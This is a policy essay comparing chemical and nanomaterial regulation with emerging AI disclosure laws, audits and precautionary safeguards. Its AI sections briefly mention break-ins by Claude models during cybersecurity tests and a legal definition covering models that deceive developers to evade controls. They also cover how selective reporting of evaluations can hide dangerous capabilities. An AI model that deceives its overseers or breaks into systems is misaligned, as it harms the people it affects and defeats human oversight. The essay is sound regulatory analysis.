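In March 2006 Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) proposed a two-year scheme under which companies would voluntarily report on their nanomaterials. It sent the proposal to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. Some respondents wanted reporting to be compulsory from the outset so that the answers would be representative. Defra (2006) replied that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion. The scheme was supposed to supply that evidence, so Defra needed information from companies before it could justify requiring them to provide it. American officials who wanted to order tests faced much the same problem.

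Defra tried to make reporting easy. It set no minimum quantity, accepted forms that companies had filled in for other governments, and promised to keep data confidential unless the owner agreed to release them. The form was long, but companies could leave parts of it blank.

The UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme opened in September 2006. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that it had received six submissions by April 2007, four from industry and two from academia. Companies told officials that they were unsure what the scheme covered and worried about resources and confidentiality. By October the total was nine, with none added in the latest quarter, according to *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007). The final total was 13, according to the UK Government's (2009) response to a critical report by the Royal Commission on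 Environmental Pollution.

The American agency, EPA, tried harder to recruit companies. Its staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and spoke at over 30 meetings. Its programme for nanoscale materials opened in January 2008 in two parts. In the basic part, companies reported what they already knew about their materials, and in the in-depth part they agreed to sponsor new tests. By December 2008, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials. Four companies had joined the in-depth part, all of them with carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle.

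Jim Willis, who directed EPA's chemical control division, called this "pretty good responsiveness for a volunteer program", though he had mixed feelings about it. *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, which quotes Willis, also cites a Lux Research estimate that as many as 1,000 companies might be making or using nanomaterials. If there were 1,000, about 3% took part.

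EPA itself tried to work out what companies had not reported. It combined a trade database and a consumer product inventory with the submissions it had received by September 2008, and estimated that companies were selling about 91 existing chemicals in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of them. For 13 of those 28, companies had reported only research and development, which left 15 chemicals, or 16% of the total, with any report of commercial production.

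The figure of 91 is a rough estimate. EPA counted a chemical in the trade database as commercial if suppliers listed at least five forms of it, a cut-off it chose because suppliers seemed to make many of the rarer ones to order. But even if the true total was half as large, the submissions would have shown commercial production of only a third of those chemicals. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, the information EPA most needed. EPA still judged that the programme "can be considered successful", but conceded that many of the gaps it had hoped to fill remained.

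Missing answers matter more when companies with worrying results are less likely to report than when answers are missing at random. Suppose that 100 companies have tested their materials and 20 of them found something worrying. If 30% of the companies with clean results volunteer a report, but only 10% of those with worrying results do, the regulator receives 24 clean reports and 2 worrying ones. Worrying results then make up about 8% of the reports instead of 20%. Publicity that raised both response rates in the same proportion would not change that share. Nobody knows whether nanomaterial companies behaved this way, and a voluntary scheme gives the regulator no way to find out.

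OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011) compared nine surveys from eight countries. Six had response rates below 40%, one was between 40% and 60%, and two were above 80%. Officials credited the better rates partly to a legal duty to respond, and partly to good consultants, thorough consultation and having a public health authority collect the answers. Because the surveys differed in all these ways, the effect of the legal duty can't be separated from the rest. Compulsion also seems to have limits, since even the countries with high response rates found the data incomplete or less detailed than they had hoped.

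### What compulsion produced

After seeing companies largely reject the voluntary British and American schemes, other governments were turning to compulsory ones by early 2009, as Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, noted in *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009). France was the first to introduce one. Since 2013, anyone in France who manufactures, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form has had to declare it to a national register called R-Nano.

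Making reporting compulsory got companies to participate. The register received 52,000 reports for the years 2013 to 2017, which showed that companies were making or importing more than 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year. But the French agency that manages the register found that 90% of the data characterising the materials, such as particle size, surface area and surface charge, were unusable, and that only 10% of the reports gave correct information about how the materials were used.

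ANSES's *Nanomaterials*, the agency's summary of its findings, attributes the bad data to exemptions that the government had granted to help companies get used to the system. The difficulty of measuring particle size probably explains some of the bad data, but it cannot be the main explanation, since a company can say what it uses a powder for without measuring the particles. ANSES asked the government to end the exemptions and to consider a system for checking the data, which the register lacked.

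A very small check would have revealed the problem. If unusable sets of measurements were as common in the first year as they were overall, an official who read 20 randomly chosen sets would probably have found about 18 unusable.

According to ANSES's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 13 mars 2025* (2025), the minutes of an expert committee, the government spent some years gradually relaxing the disclosure duties below what the original legislation required, and has only recently tightened them. The committee had overseen a three-year attempt to use the data to identify situations where people are exposed and to set public health priorities, and it unanimously adopted the conclusions of that work.

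Public bodies had struggled to use the register to set up epidemiological studies or to document the exposure of workers and people living near factories, but the committee thought that data quality was not necessarily the reason. The register covers substances but not finished products, which may account for much of the public's exposure. Occupational doctors and many researchers also had no access to it.

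The register has still been useful. A review published by Germany's environment ministry, BMUV, describes how analysts used the French data to inventory the ways nanomaterials might escape into the environment. They included 188 materials for which the register gave quantities. Neither voluntary scheme provided nearly enough information for this kind of work.

REACH drew a much smaller response when its requirements for nanoforms took effect in January 2020 and companies had to update their registrations. The Nanotechnology Industries Association (NIA) relayed figures that the European Chemicals Agency gave national officials that year. The agency had received 123 dossiers by the end of March, which it said was fewer than expected. Of these, 29 came from lead companies, 90 from other members of joint registrations, who mostly rely on the lead company's data, and 4 from companies registering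 alone. Another 37 submissions arrived by the end of May, bringing the number of substances covered to 54.

Part of the gap between the 54 substances registered in the whole EU and the 188 materials in France's register may be lawful, because REACH registration starts at 1 tonne a year, ten thousand times the French threshold. In the OECD's comparison, 106 companies handled less than 10 kilograms a year of the most common nanomaterials, and only 28 handled more than a tonne. The two counts also group materials differently, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance.

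Companies also complained to the European Chemicals Agency that they lacked access to suitable test methods, and the agency asked them whether laboratories had enough capacity. Its completeness checks eventually passed 74% of submissions. The most common failing was the justification for treating several nanoforms as one set, a scientific argument that a company can hardly make without comparable measurements.

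The United States replaced its voluntary programme with a reporting rule in 2017, nine years after the programme began. Companies had to declare a material's chemical identity, production volume, methods of manufacture, uses, exposures and releases, along with any health and safety data they had, as *Nanoparticles in Construction Materials and Other Applications, and Implications of Nanoparticle Use* summarises. For materials already on the market, they had to file a single report covering the previous three years. Companies had to report only what they knew or could reasonably find out, so the rule brought existing studies out of company files but did not require companies to test untested materials.

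EPA's later rule on PFAS shows that mandatory reporting can also go years without producing any reports. In December 2019 Congress ordered the agency to collect reports from everyone who had manufactured or imported PFAS since 2011. EPA issued the rule in October 2023 and planned to start accepting reports in November 2024. It then postponed the opening to July 2025 and again to April 2026, mainly because its reporting software was not ready. In November 2025 it proposed to exempt imported finished goods, by-products, impurities and mixtures containing less than 0.1% PFAS.

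There is a decent case for the exemptions, since a shop that imports frying pans may not know what is in the coating. But finished goods are one of the main ways PFAS reach people, and the exempted importers are often the only firms in the country that could ask the foreign manufacturer what is in them. Six years after Congress gave the order, EPA had not accepted any reports under the rule.

### Deciding what companies must report

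When laboratories use different methods, a result means little unless they explain how they got it. Several respondents to Defra's consultation pointed out that many techniques for measuring nanomaterials were not standardised, so Defra asked companies for details of their methods. This was right, and probably more useful than requiring a single method before scientists knew which one worked.

An equivalent request to an AI developer would cover the number of attempts at each task, the tools and computing power the model could use, the effort spent improving its performance, how the testers graded the answers, and whether they tested the released version. All of these can change a score substantially. Developers already have this information, so reporting it would add little work.

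Companies also need to know whether negative and inconclusive results count. They should. Suppose that an evaluation detects a dangerous capability in 70% of the models that have it, and that a developer runs five independent evaluations of a dangerous model but publishes only the most reassuring one. The chance that at least one of the five misses the capability is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

so the developer could truthfully publish a clean result 83% of the time. A regulator can prevent this by requiring a list of every evaluation that the developer started, including those it abandoned, with a reason for each. A list made before testing begins is better still, because it is harder to leave something off.

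Some of the most important information a company can disclose is a suspicion of harm rather than a test result. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended a legal duty to report any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous, with some immunity from prosecution for companies that complied. The UK Government agreed that such early warnings would be very useful but declined to legislate, preferring to rely on existing contacts with industry. American law has had a comparable duty since 1976, requiring chemical companies to tell EPA immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk.

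Enforcement of that duty also shows why the size of penalties matters. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a PFAS used to make Teflon. The information included evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The settlement was a record for EPA at the time but small relative to DuPont's annual sales of more than $25 billion. A company comparing the cost of disclosure with a fine of that size, payable more than twenty years later and only if someone finds out, has little financial reason to report.

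Confidentiality is harder to settle, because companies have some good reasons for wanting it. Defra promised companies so much confidentiality that the public could expect only general quarterly updates. EPA could not give details of many submissions because the companies had claimed them as confidential business information. The French legislation that created the register also made a great deal of information about substances' identities secret, and ANSES has asked the government to reconsider.

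Defra asked companies to indicate when they had data but did not wish to disclose them, a practice that deserves wider use. Otherwise, a blank on a form can mean either that nobody did the study or that the company is withholding it. The regulator may need to pay for a test in the first case, but in the second it needs only to ask for the data or use a legal power to compel disclosure.

Short deadlines seem to do little harm if officials time them well. Countries in the OECD comparison found that two to four months was more than adequate for a survey, as long as it avoided the summer holidays. They also advised asking for a few basic facts first and then following up with particular companies. The French and American experience supports this advice. Through R-Nano, France asked tens of thousands of times for measurements that it mostly could not use. ANSES might have learned more from a short,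 properly checked form on identity, quantity and use.

### Disclosure laws for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law of this kind for advanced AI. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part.

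The law lets developers choose their own evaluations, which is sensible while nobody has validated any, but it also gives them a lot of freedom in describing those evaluations. A company could probably comply with a summary that omits the number of attempts or the model's computing allowance, leaving readers no way to judge a reassuring result. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. A separate prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits how far a developer can exploit this.

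New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The state has opened a register for them. Like California, New York regulates mainly by making companies describe their own procedures.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for much more detail about evaluations. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories agree to put enough effort into elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes its evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

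Requiring random samples is clever because it lets an official see flaws that a score doesn't show, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers. But five samples is rather few. If 20% of the graded answers contain an error, a sample of five has a 67% chance of including at least one, and that chance falls to 23% if the error rate is 5%.

Europe's rules are weaker on public disclosure. Developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. In California, developers publish the main documents but may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. This comes close to Defra's distinction between missing data and withheld data.

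Some secrecy about AI tests is unavoidable because dangerous details could be misused. That risk justifies showing those details only to a regulator, under strict conditions, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts.

The laws differ most visibly in how quickly a developer must report an incident. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU Code sets the limit by type of harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health or property. It also accepts a short first report followed by fuller ones, so a developer doesn't have to choose between speed and accuracy.

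The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

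The four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches seems more likely to cover them. Yet other developers could learn most from these cases, because the cause was a configuration error that anyone might make. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason, so that they can learn from errors before someone is hurt.

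**Audits.** Illinois went further than the other two states. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the California law but also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described it as the first state law to do so. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, without obliging it to have any audit. The EU Code expects independent evaluation of most models, with exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. (Several companies have also let assessors in by private agreement.)

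The French register supports the Illinois approach, because it accumulated 52,000 reports without any proper check on their quality. However, audits of models are more limited than financial audits. An accountant can compare a company's books with bank statements, but for most dangerous capabilities nobody has an independent record of what a model can do. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the evaluations it listed, used the stated allowance, and reported failures as well as successes, but until someone validates the evaluations, the auditor cannot confirm that a model with a low score is harmless. A certificate that did not make this difference clear could leave the public worse informed than if there had been no audit.

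**Penalties.** California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million for each violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The state penalties may still have some effect, because a public finding that a company lied about a catastrophic risk would hurt it far more than the fine. Somebody has to discover the lie first, which is why SB 53 also protects employees who report such risks.

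### Disclosure as a substitute for action

Before Britain's scheme began, civil society groups complained to Defra that the scheme would gather evidence for two years while doing little about the possible environmental risks. They wanted the government to prevent the release of free nanomaterials into the environment until it had a way to assess them. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, supported the scheme on the condition that it did not delay research into health and environmental effects.

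Later events in Britain are some of the best evidence for this objection. The voluntary scheme closed in 2008 with 13 responses. The Royal Commission recommended compulsory reporting, and so did the Royal Society, as it told a House of Lords inquiry in *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food*. In June 2009 the government replied that it might start with a revised voluntary scheme, and would reconsider compulsion if industry did not respond to that one either. Its 2010 strategy, published four years after Defra's consultation, still promised only to "explore" a new reporting scheme with a broader scope, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills.

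Disclosure may not have displaced any other measure. Defra believed it lacked the evidence to justify even compulsory reporting, so the same ministers seem unlikely to have banned releases in 2006 had the scheme not existed. But a government with a programme running can more easily answer when someone asks what it is doing.

Disclosure can also change companies' behaviour without any further rule. Starting in the late 1980s, Congress required American factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade. Other regulations and changes in how companies estimated their releases caused some of the decline, and researchers still dispute how much publicity contributed. It is plausible that publicity helped, because managers, investors and neighbours could all see the same figures. Disclosure would have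 much less of this effect if only a regulator could read the reports, or if they were AI evaluations that hardly anyone outside the field could interpret.

Information also has little effect if the agency receiving it has no power to act on it. SB 53 gives California no authority to stop the release of a model, even if the developer's own report is alarming. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A worrying report to the AI Office can therefore lead to these measures if officials understand it and are willing to act.

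The most practical answer to the objection is to decide in advance what happens if disclosure fails. Defra promised in 2006 that if the evidence showed a need for further controls it would "take action in the most rapid manner possible", but it never said how much evidence it would need, or what it would do if companies sent hardly any. It could have announced that reporting would become compulsory after twelve months unless, say, half of the known manufacturers had taken part. Defra had received six submissions after seven months, so companies and ministers would both have known to expect compulsory reporting.

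## Permitting use under interim conditions

A regulator that has a worrying report about a product but no accepted test can allow its use under conditions that keep exposure low, instead of banning it or leaving it unrestricted. Workers who never inhale a powder are safer even if nobody knows how toxic it is. Governments have tried other stopgaps, such as surrogate tests for donated blood and the EU's interim criteria for endocrine disruptors, but the clearest example of conditional permission is the US system for new industrial chemicals. AI developers now do something similar with their own models.

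### How EPA reviews a chemical without test data

A company that wants to make a new chemical starts by sending EPA a notice. According to EPA, the notice covers the production volume, intended use, by-products and impurities, disposal, releases to the environment and human exposure. The company must include any test results it already has, but it doesn't have to run new tests first. EPA's archived page *Assessing Risk* reports that fewer than half of notices included toxicity data.

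Agency staff then try to predict the missing results. Under the schedule in EPA (2015), a team of chemists, biologists, toxicologists and information specialists meets between days 9 and 13 of the 90-day review. They look for *analogues*, similar chemicals that have already been tested, and run structure-activity models.

One of the simplest of these models comes from Könemann's 1981 experiments on guppies and 50 industrial pollutants:

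log(1/LC50) = 0.87 × log Kow − 4.87

LC50 is the concentration, in micromoles per litre, that kills half the fish. Kow measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. For a chemical with a Kow of 1,000, the formula predicts an LC50 of about 180, and each tenfold increase in Kow makes the chemical about 7.4 times as toxic. An analyst can therefore make a reasonable guess at the toxicity of a chemical that nobody has tested on fish.

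The formula works for small molecules that dissolve and that poison fish by a simple, common mechanism. A carbon nanotube dissolves in neither octanol nor water, so it has no useful octanol-water partition coefficient (Kow), and staff have to rely on analogues. The Environmental Defense Fund credited the agency with pioneering predictive methods but called the reviews a "guessing game" because the methods were so limited.

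EDF was describing the law before 2016, when a company could start production if EPA had not acted by the end of the review. Congress reversed that default. Now, as EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains, nobody may make a new chemical until the agency has reached one of five conclusions:

| EPA's conclusion | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | EPA must act against the risk |
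| There is too little information for a reasoned evaluation | EPA must issue an order |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | EPA must issue an order |
| Production is large, with substantial release or exposure | EPA must issue an order |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start |

An order under section 5(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act limits how companies may make, use or dispose of a chemical, and can require tests. For new chemicals, a lack of information is now a sufficient reason for an order, so EPA largely no longer needs evidence of a risk before it can demand more evidence. If the agency misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the fee, but the company still has to wait.

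### Orders for carbon nanotubes

In October 2008 EPA told manufacturers that carbon nanotubes were a different substance from graphite, so companies had to notify the agency before making them. In its early decisions on nanoscale materials, EPA required gloves and respirators and limited releases to the environment where it saw a need. By late 2008 it had also allowed fewer than ten materials under exemptions, all with tight controls on exposure.

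An order to one company required a 90-day inhalation study of its nanotubes in rats. Another order, from December 2012, banned U.S. production of four types of nanotube and capped total imports at a confidential amount, according to Bergeson's *EPA Promulgates Final SNURs for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes and Infused Carbon Nanostructures* (2014).

Orders often let a company start selling and require an expensive study only when production is about to pass a stated volume. Early sales help pay for the study, and fewer people handle the material before the results arrive. But a company that stays below the volume never has to do the study, even if its few workers are heavily exposed.

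### Fresh notice for a significant new use

An order binds only the company that receives it. Once that company starts production, its chemical goes on the inventory, and competitors could then make it without telling EPA. To prevent this, the agency issues a *significant new use rule*. The rule lists activities outside the approved conditions, such as working without a specified respirator, and anyone planning one of them must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance.

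EPA's *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rule* (2011) covers one company's nanotubes, each made of several tubes nested inside one another. EPA suspected that they could damage the lungs and immune system and cause mutations, based on tests of other nanotubes and other fine dusts that barely dissolve. A company had to notify EPA before using the nanotubes in anything except plastic composites and supports for industrial catalysts, or before letting workers who were likely to be exposed handle them without gloves and full-face respirators. Nanotubes already embedded in hardened plastic were exempt.

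The manufacturer objected that some of the studies existed only as abstracts of unpublished talks, and that EPA had not assessed the doses in them. EPA replied that it only had to establish that harmful effects could occur under reasonably anticipated exposure, and did not have to calculate the risk or find a safe dose.

The manufacturer also pointed out that the evidence was about inhalation, which gave no reason to require gloves. EPA replied by citing its own summary, in which it expected the body to absorb nanotubes poorly by every route, and argued that poor absorption through the skin was still some absorption. The manufacturer had the stronger argument, but gloves are cheap enough to be worth requiring even if the hazard is unlikely. If they cost $300 per worker a year and would prevent $100,000 of harm if the hazard is real, they are worthwhile at any probability above 0.3%, though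 the same evidence would have been a poor basis for a ban.

Another commenter asked why the rule did not restrict releases to water, as rules for other nanotubes did. The manufacturer had mentioned such releases in its original notice and EPA had not restricted them then, so they were now an existing use that the agency could not call new. A condition that officials omit at the start can thus be difficult to add later, which is a good reason to start strict and relax. (EPA does prevent one obvious trick. It counts a use as new if it began after the agency *proposed* the rule, so a company cannot escape by starting in a hurry.)

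A July 2026 rule for nanotubes in batteries is much more detailed. *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes its terms.

| | 2011 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Plastic composites, catalyst supports | Additive in battery manufacture, up to a confidential concentration |
| Respirator | Full-face, with N100 filters | Protection factor of 1,000 at most sites and 50 at a few, until monitoring results arrive |
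| Engineering controls | No minimum efficiency | At least 94% efficient during processing |
| Releases to water | Unrestricted | Restricted |

A protection factor of 1,000 means that the wearer should breathe in no more than a thousandth of the concentration in the room. Together with controls that capture 94% of the dust, such a respirator leaves 0.06 ÷ 1,000, or 0.006%, of the original exposure. A factor of 50, the usual rating for a full-face mask with filters, leaves 0.12%. Once an employer has measured the dust, the required respirator depends on the result. This gives the employer a reason to measure, because a low reading could allow lighter and cheaper equipment.

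By 2011 EPA had issued more than 1,400 of these rules but received only about five notices of significant new uses a year. A notice takes 30 to 170 hours to prepare, which would not deter a company with a valuable product. Most companies presumably keep to the conditions or drop the new use, although the number of notices would be just as low if some were breaking the rules without telling EPA. In either case, EPA gets little new evidence from the notices, and rules that were meant to prompt a fresh review work mainly as standing restrictions.

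### The American system in 2026

The main complaint about the current system is delay. Prero, Culleen and colleagues, in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, found that EPA completed 135 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165, and that reviews took several years on average. The few notices that arrived and received a decision within the year took less than six months, but this is weak evidence that the agency is speeding up, because slower reviews would not have finished within the year.

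According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), 571 submissions were waiting on June 1, 2026, slightly fewer than in January. By then, the agency had found only 13 submissions that year unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. It found that all the others it finished reviewing "may present" one, and so required orders. If nearly every chemical receives this finding, it can't help a buyer tell worrying chemicals from ordinary ones, but the conditions in each order are more informative.

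EPA is supposed to start work on a significant new use rule, or decide against one, within 90 days of an order. But in late 2025, 148 chemicals were still waiting for a proposed rule and 194 for a final one. Prero and colleagues, who work at law firms, call this delay a significant obstacle to selling new chemicals. The delay also leaves a gap in protection, because until EPA acts, the order's conditions may bind only the original company.

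A law of September 2, 2026 has kept the system funded for now by extending EPA's power to charge companies for reviews (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Environmental groups think the agency is too lenient. In August, two of them challenged its approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Others have sued over the procedures EPA adopted in 2024 (EPA, 2024). Those procedures bar PFAS from the fast exemptions for low volumes and low exposure, but the groups argue that some other persistent chemicals can still get through.

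### "No data, no market"

The EU puts more of the work on the company. Under REACH's registration requirement, titled "No data, no market", a company must supply safety data before it starts making or importing a chemical. Even in the lowest tonnage band, a new chemical normally needs tests for effects such as skin irritation, mutations in bacteria and short-term poisoning of water fleas, while an American company can file a notice with none of these.

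The slogan overstates the rule somewhat. The European Chemicals Agency normally has three weeks to check that a registration is complete, but not that the data are right, and the company can then start selling the chemical. For the more expensive animal studies, which apply from 100 tonnes a year, the company first submits a proposal for each test. It can sell the chemical while officials consider the proposal and the laboratory does the work. Some chemicals already on sale when REACH took effect in 2007 did not have to be registered until 2018.

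The European approach seems better for an ordinary chemical, because accepted tests exist and someone has to pay for them. It is weaker when a hazard has no accepted test, as was the case with nanomaterials. An American order can require gloves and a respirator without waiting for a test. The EU can also restrict a chemical, but through a separate, slower procedure after the company has entered the market.

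The registration rule remained in force in 2026. The European Commission had planned to propose a broader revision of REACH by the end of 2025, but its scrutiny board rejected the impact assessment that September, and the Commission missed that deadline.

### Dividing by ten

When toxicologists have some data but not enough, regulators often calculate a provisional safe dose with default *safety factors*. Suppose rats show no ill effects from 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day, and that this is the highest dose without an effect. A regulator divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, and by another 10 because an important study, perhaps on reproduction, is missing:

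50 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg a day

For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, the limit is 3.5 milligrams a day.

The factors of 10 are conventions. Toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a combined factor of 100 for food additives in the 1950s, and later research gave it rough support. Multiplying the factors also makes the result more cautious than any one of them suggests. Suppose a typical chemical needs no adjustment for any of the three uncertainties, and a factor of 10 is enough for 95% of chemicals in each case. If the uncertainties are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a total factor of 54 would be enough for 95% of chemicals, and a factor of 1,000 would be enough for about 99.8%.

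That extra caution can be worth having. The third factor, a fixed penalty for missing data, also gives the company a clear reason to produce them, much as the battery rule rewards employers for measuring dust. If the company does the missing study and it doesn't reveal an effect at a lower dose, the limit can rise from 0.05 to 0.5.

The method depends on a relevant test. If nobody examined the rats for hormonal effects, 50 has not been shown to be a no-effect dose for those effects, and we don't know how much protection a thousandth of it provides. Some scientists also doubt that every endocrine disruptor has a safe dose. If they are right, dividing by a larger number reduces the risk but cannot identify a risk-free dose.

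### A workplace limit based on the instruments

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that recommends workplace limits, had animal data on carbon nanotubes but could not measure very low concentrations of them in air. In 2010 it therefore proposed a limit of 7 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a working day, which was about the lowest concentration its standard method could measure reliably. When NIOSH published its final recommendation in 2013, it judged that the method could reliably measure 1 microgram per cubic metre and lowered the limit to match.

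Extrapolating from rats and mice, NIOSH estimated that between 0.5% and 16% of workers might develop early, mild lung changes after a working lifetime at the 1 microgram limit. These were upper estimates, and nobody knew whether the changes would make a person ill. NIOSH did not claim that the limit was safe, and it advised employers to keep exposure as far below it as they could.

The toxicology might have better justified a lower limit, but employers and inspectors could not have shown whether a workplace complied with it. So the choice was sensible as long as people understood it. But a manager who sees "1 microgram" on a safety sheet might assume that 0.9 is harmless. The method also measures elemental carbon in general, so soot from a diesel truck near an air intake can raise the reading. A factory might then spend money controlling the wrong dust.

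### Precautionary safeguards for AI models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without having established that Opus 4 needed them. The company's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that capability for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, which had helped participants more than Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's small planning trial. Sonnet 4, released on the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

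Under the stricter safeguards, separate AI models called *classifiers* monitored conversations and blocked dangerous help with weapons. To make the model's weights harder to steal, Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave its systems and required a second employee to approve sensitive access.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry anyway, and added monitoring, stricter refusals and action against users who broke its rules.

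These decisions resemble an EPA order in that both companies acted because they could not exclude a hazard. No finite number of failed attempts to find a hazard can exclude it completely. If the companies had waited for proof of danger, they would have released the models with weaker protection when people knew least about them. Both companies also applied the stricter safeguards to later, more capable models, so they did not have to argue the question again each time.

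The closest AI equivalent to a safety factor was in Anthropic's original 2023 policy. The company aimed to set its warning signs to appear well before a model reached the dangerous level, with a margin of a sixfold increase in effective training compute. Toxicologists divide a dose by 10 based partly on past comparisons between species. But nobody had comparable data on how much a sixfold increase in compute would add to a model's ability to help with a weapon, so the margin was a considered guess.

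### One model in two versions

Anthropic went further in November 2026 by releasing one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Applying different filters to different users is similar to the EPA allowing nanotubes in batteries but not elsewhere. How useful or dangerous an ability is depends greatly on who has it. A security team looking for flaws in its own software may need exactly the help that a criminal wants, and a single set of filters would have to refuse both or help both.

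The restricted version is only as secure as the process for choosing its users. Someone could lie on an application, steal a password, or work for an approved organisation and have bad intentions. Vetting users also does little to prevent a model's own misbehaviour, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. None of these conditions can be enforced for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

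### Government access and the June withdrawal

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

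A developer that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably not feel free to decline a voluntary review. There may well have been good reasons for the withdrawal, and early access is useful because officials can't set conditions on a model they have never seen. But 30 days is too short for a trial like the one in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, so officials will have to depend on quicker tests and on whatever the developer has already done.

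The AI framework differs most from chemicals law in that outsiders cannot see its criteria. EPA has to reach one of five conclusions set out in statute, and the nanotube rules show companies what they must do, even if some details are confidential. As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Officials can reasonably keep information about a particular dangerous capability secret, but if they also keep the standard secret, developers cannot prepare and nobody else can judge whether officials treat companies alike.

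### Who decides that a hazard is "not ruled out"

Officials decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and the statute requires them to ignore costs when they do. But developers judge most AI safeguards themselves, and they stand to lose money if they find one inadequate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 companies say they will make such decisions. It scored each company's published framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who would make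 the final decision.

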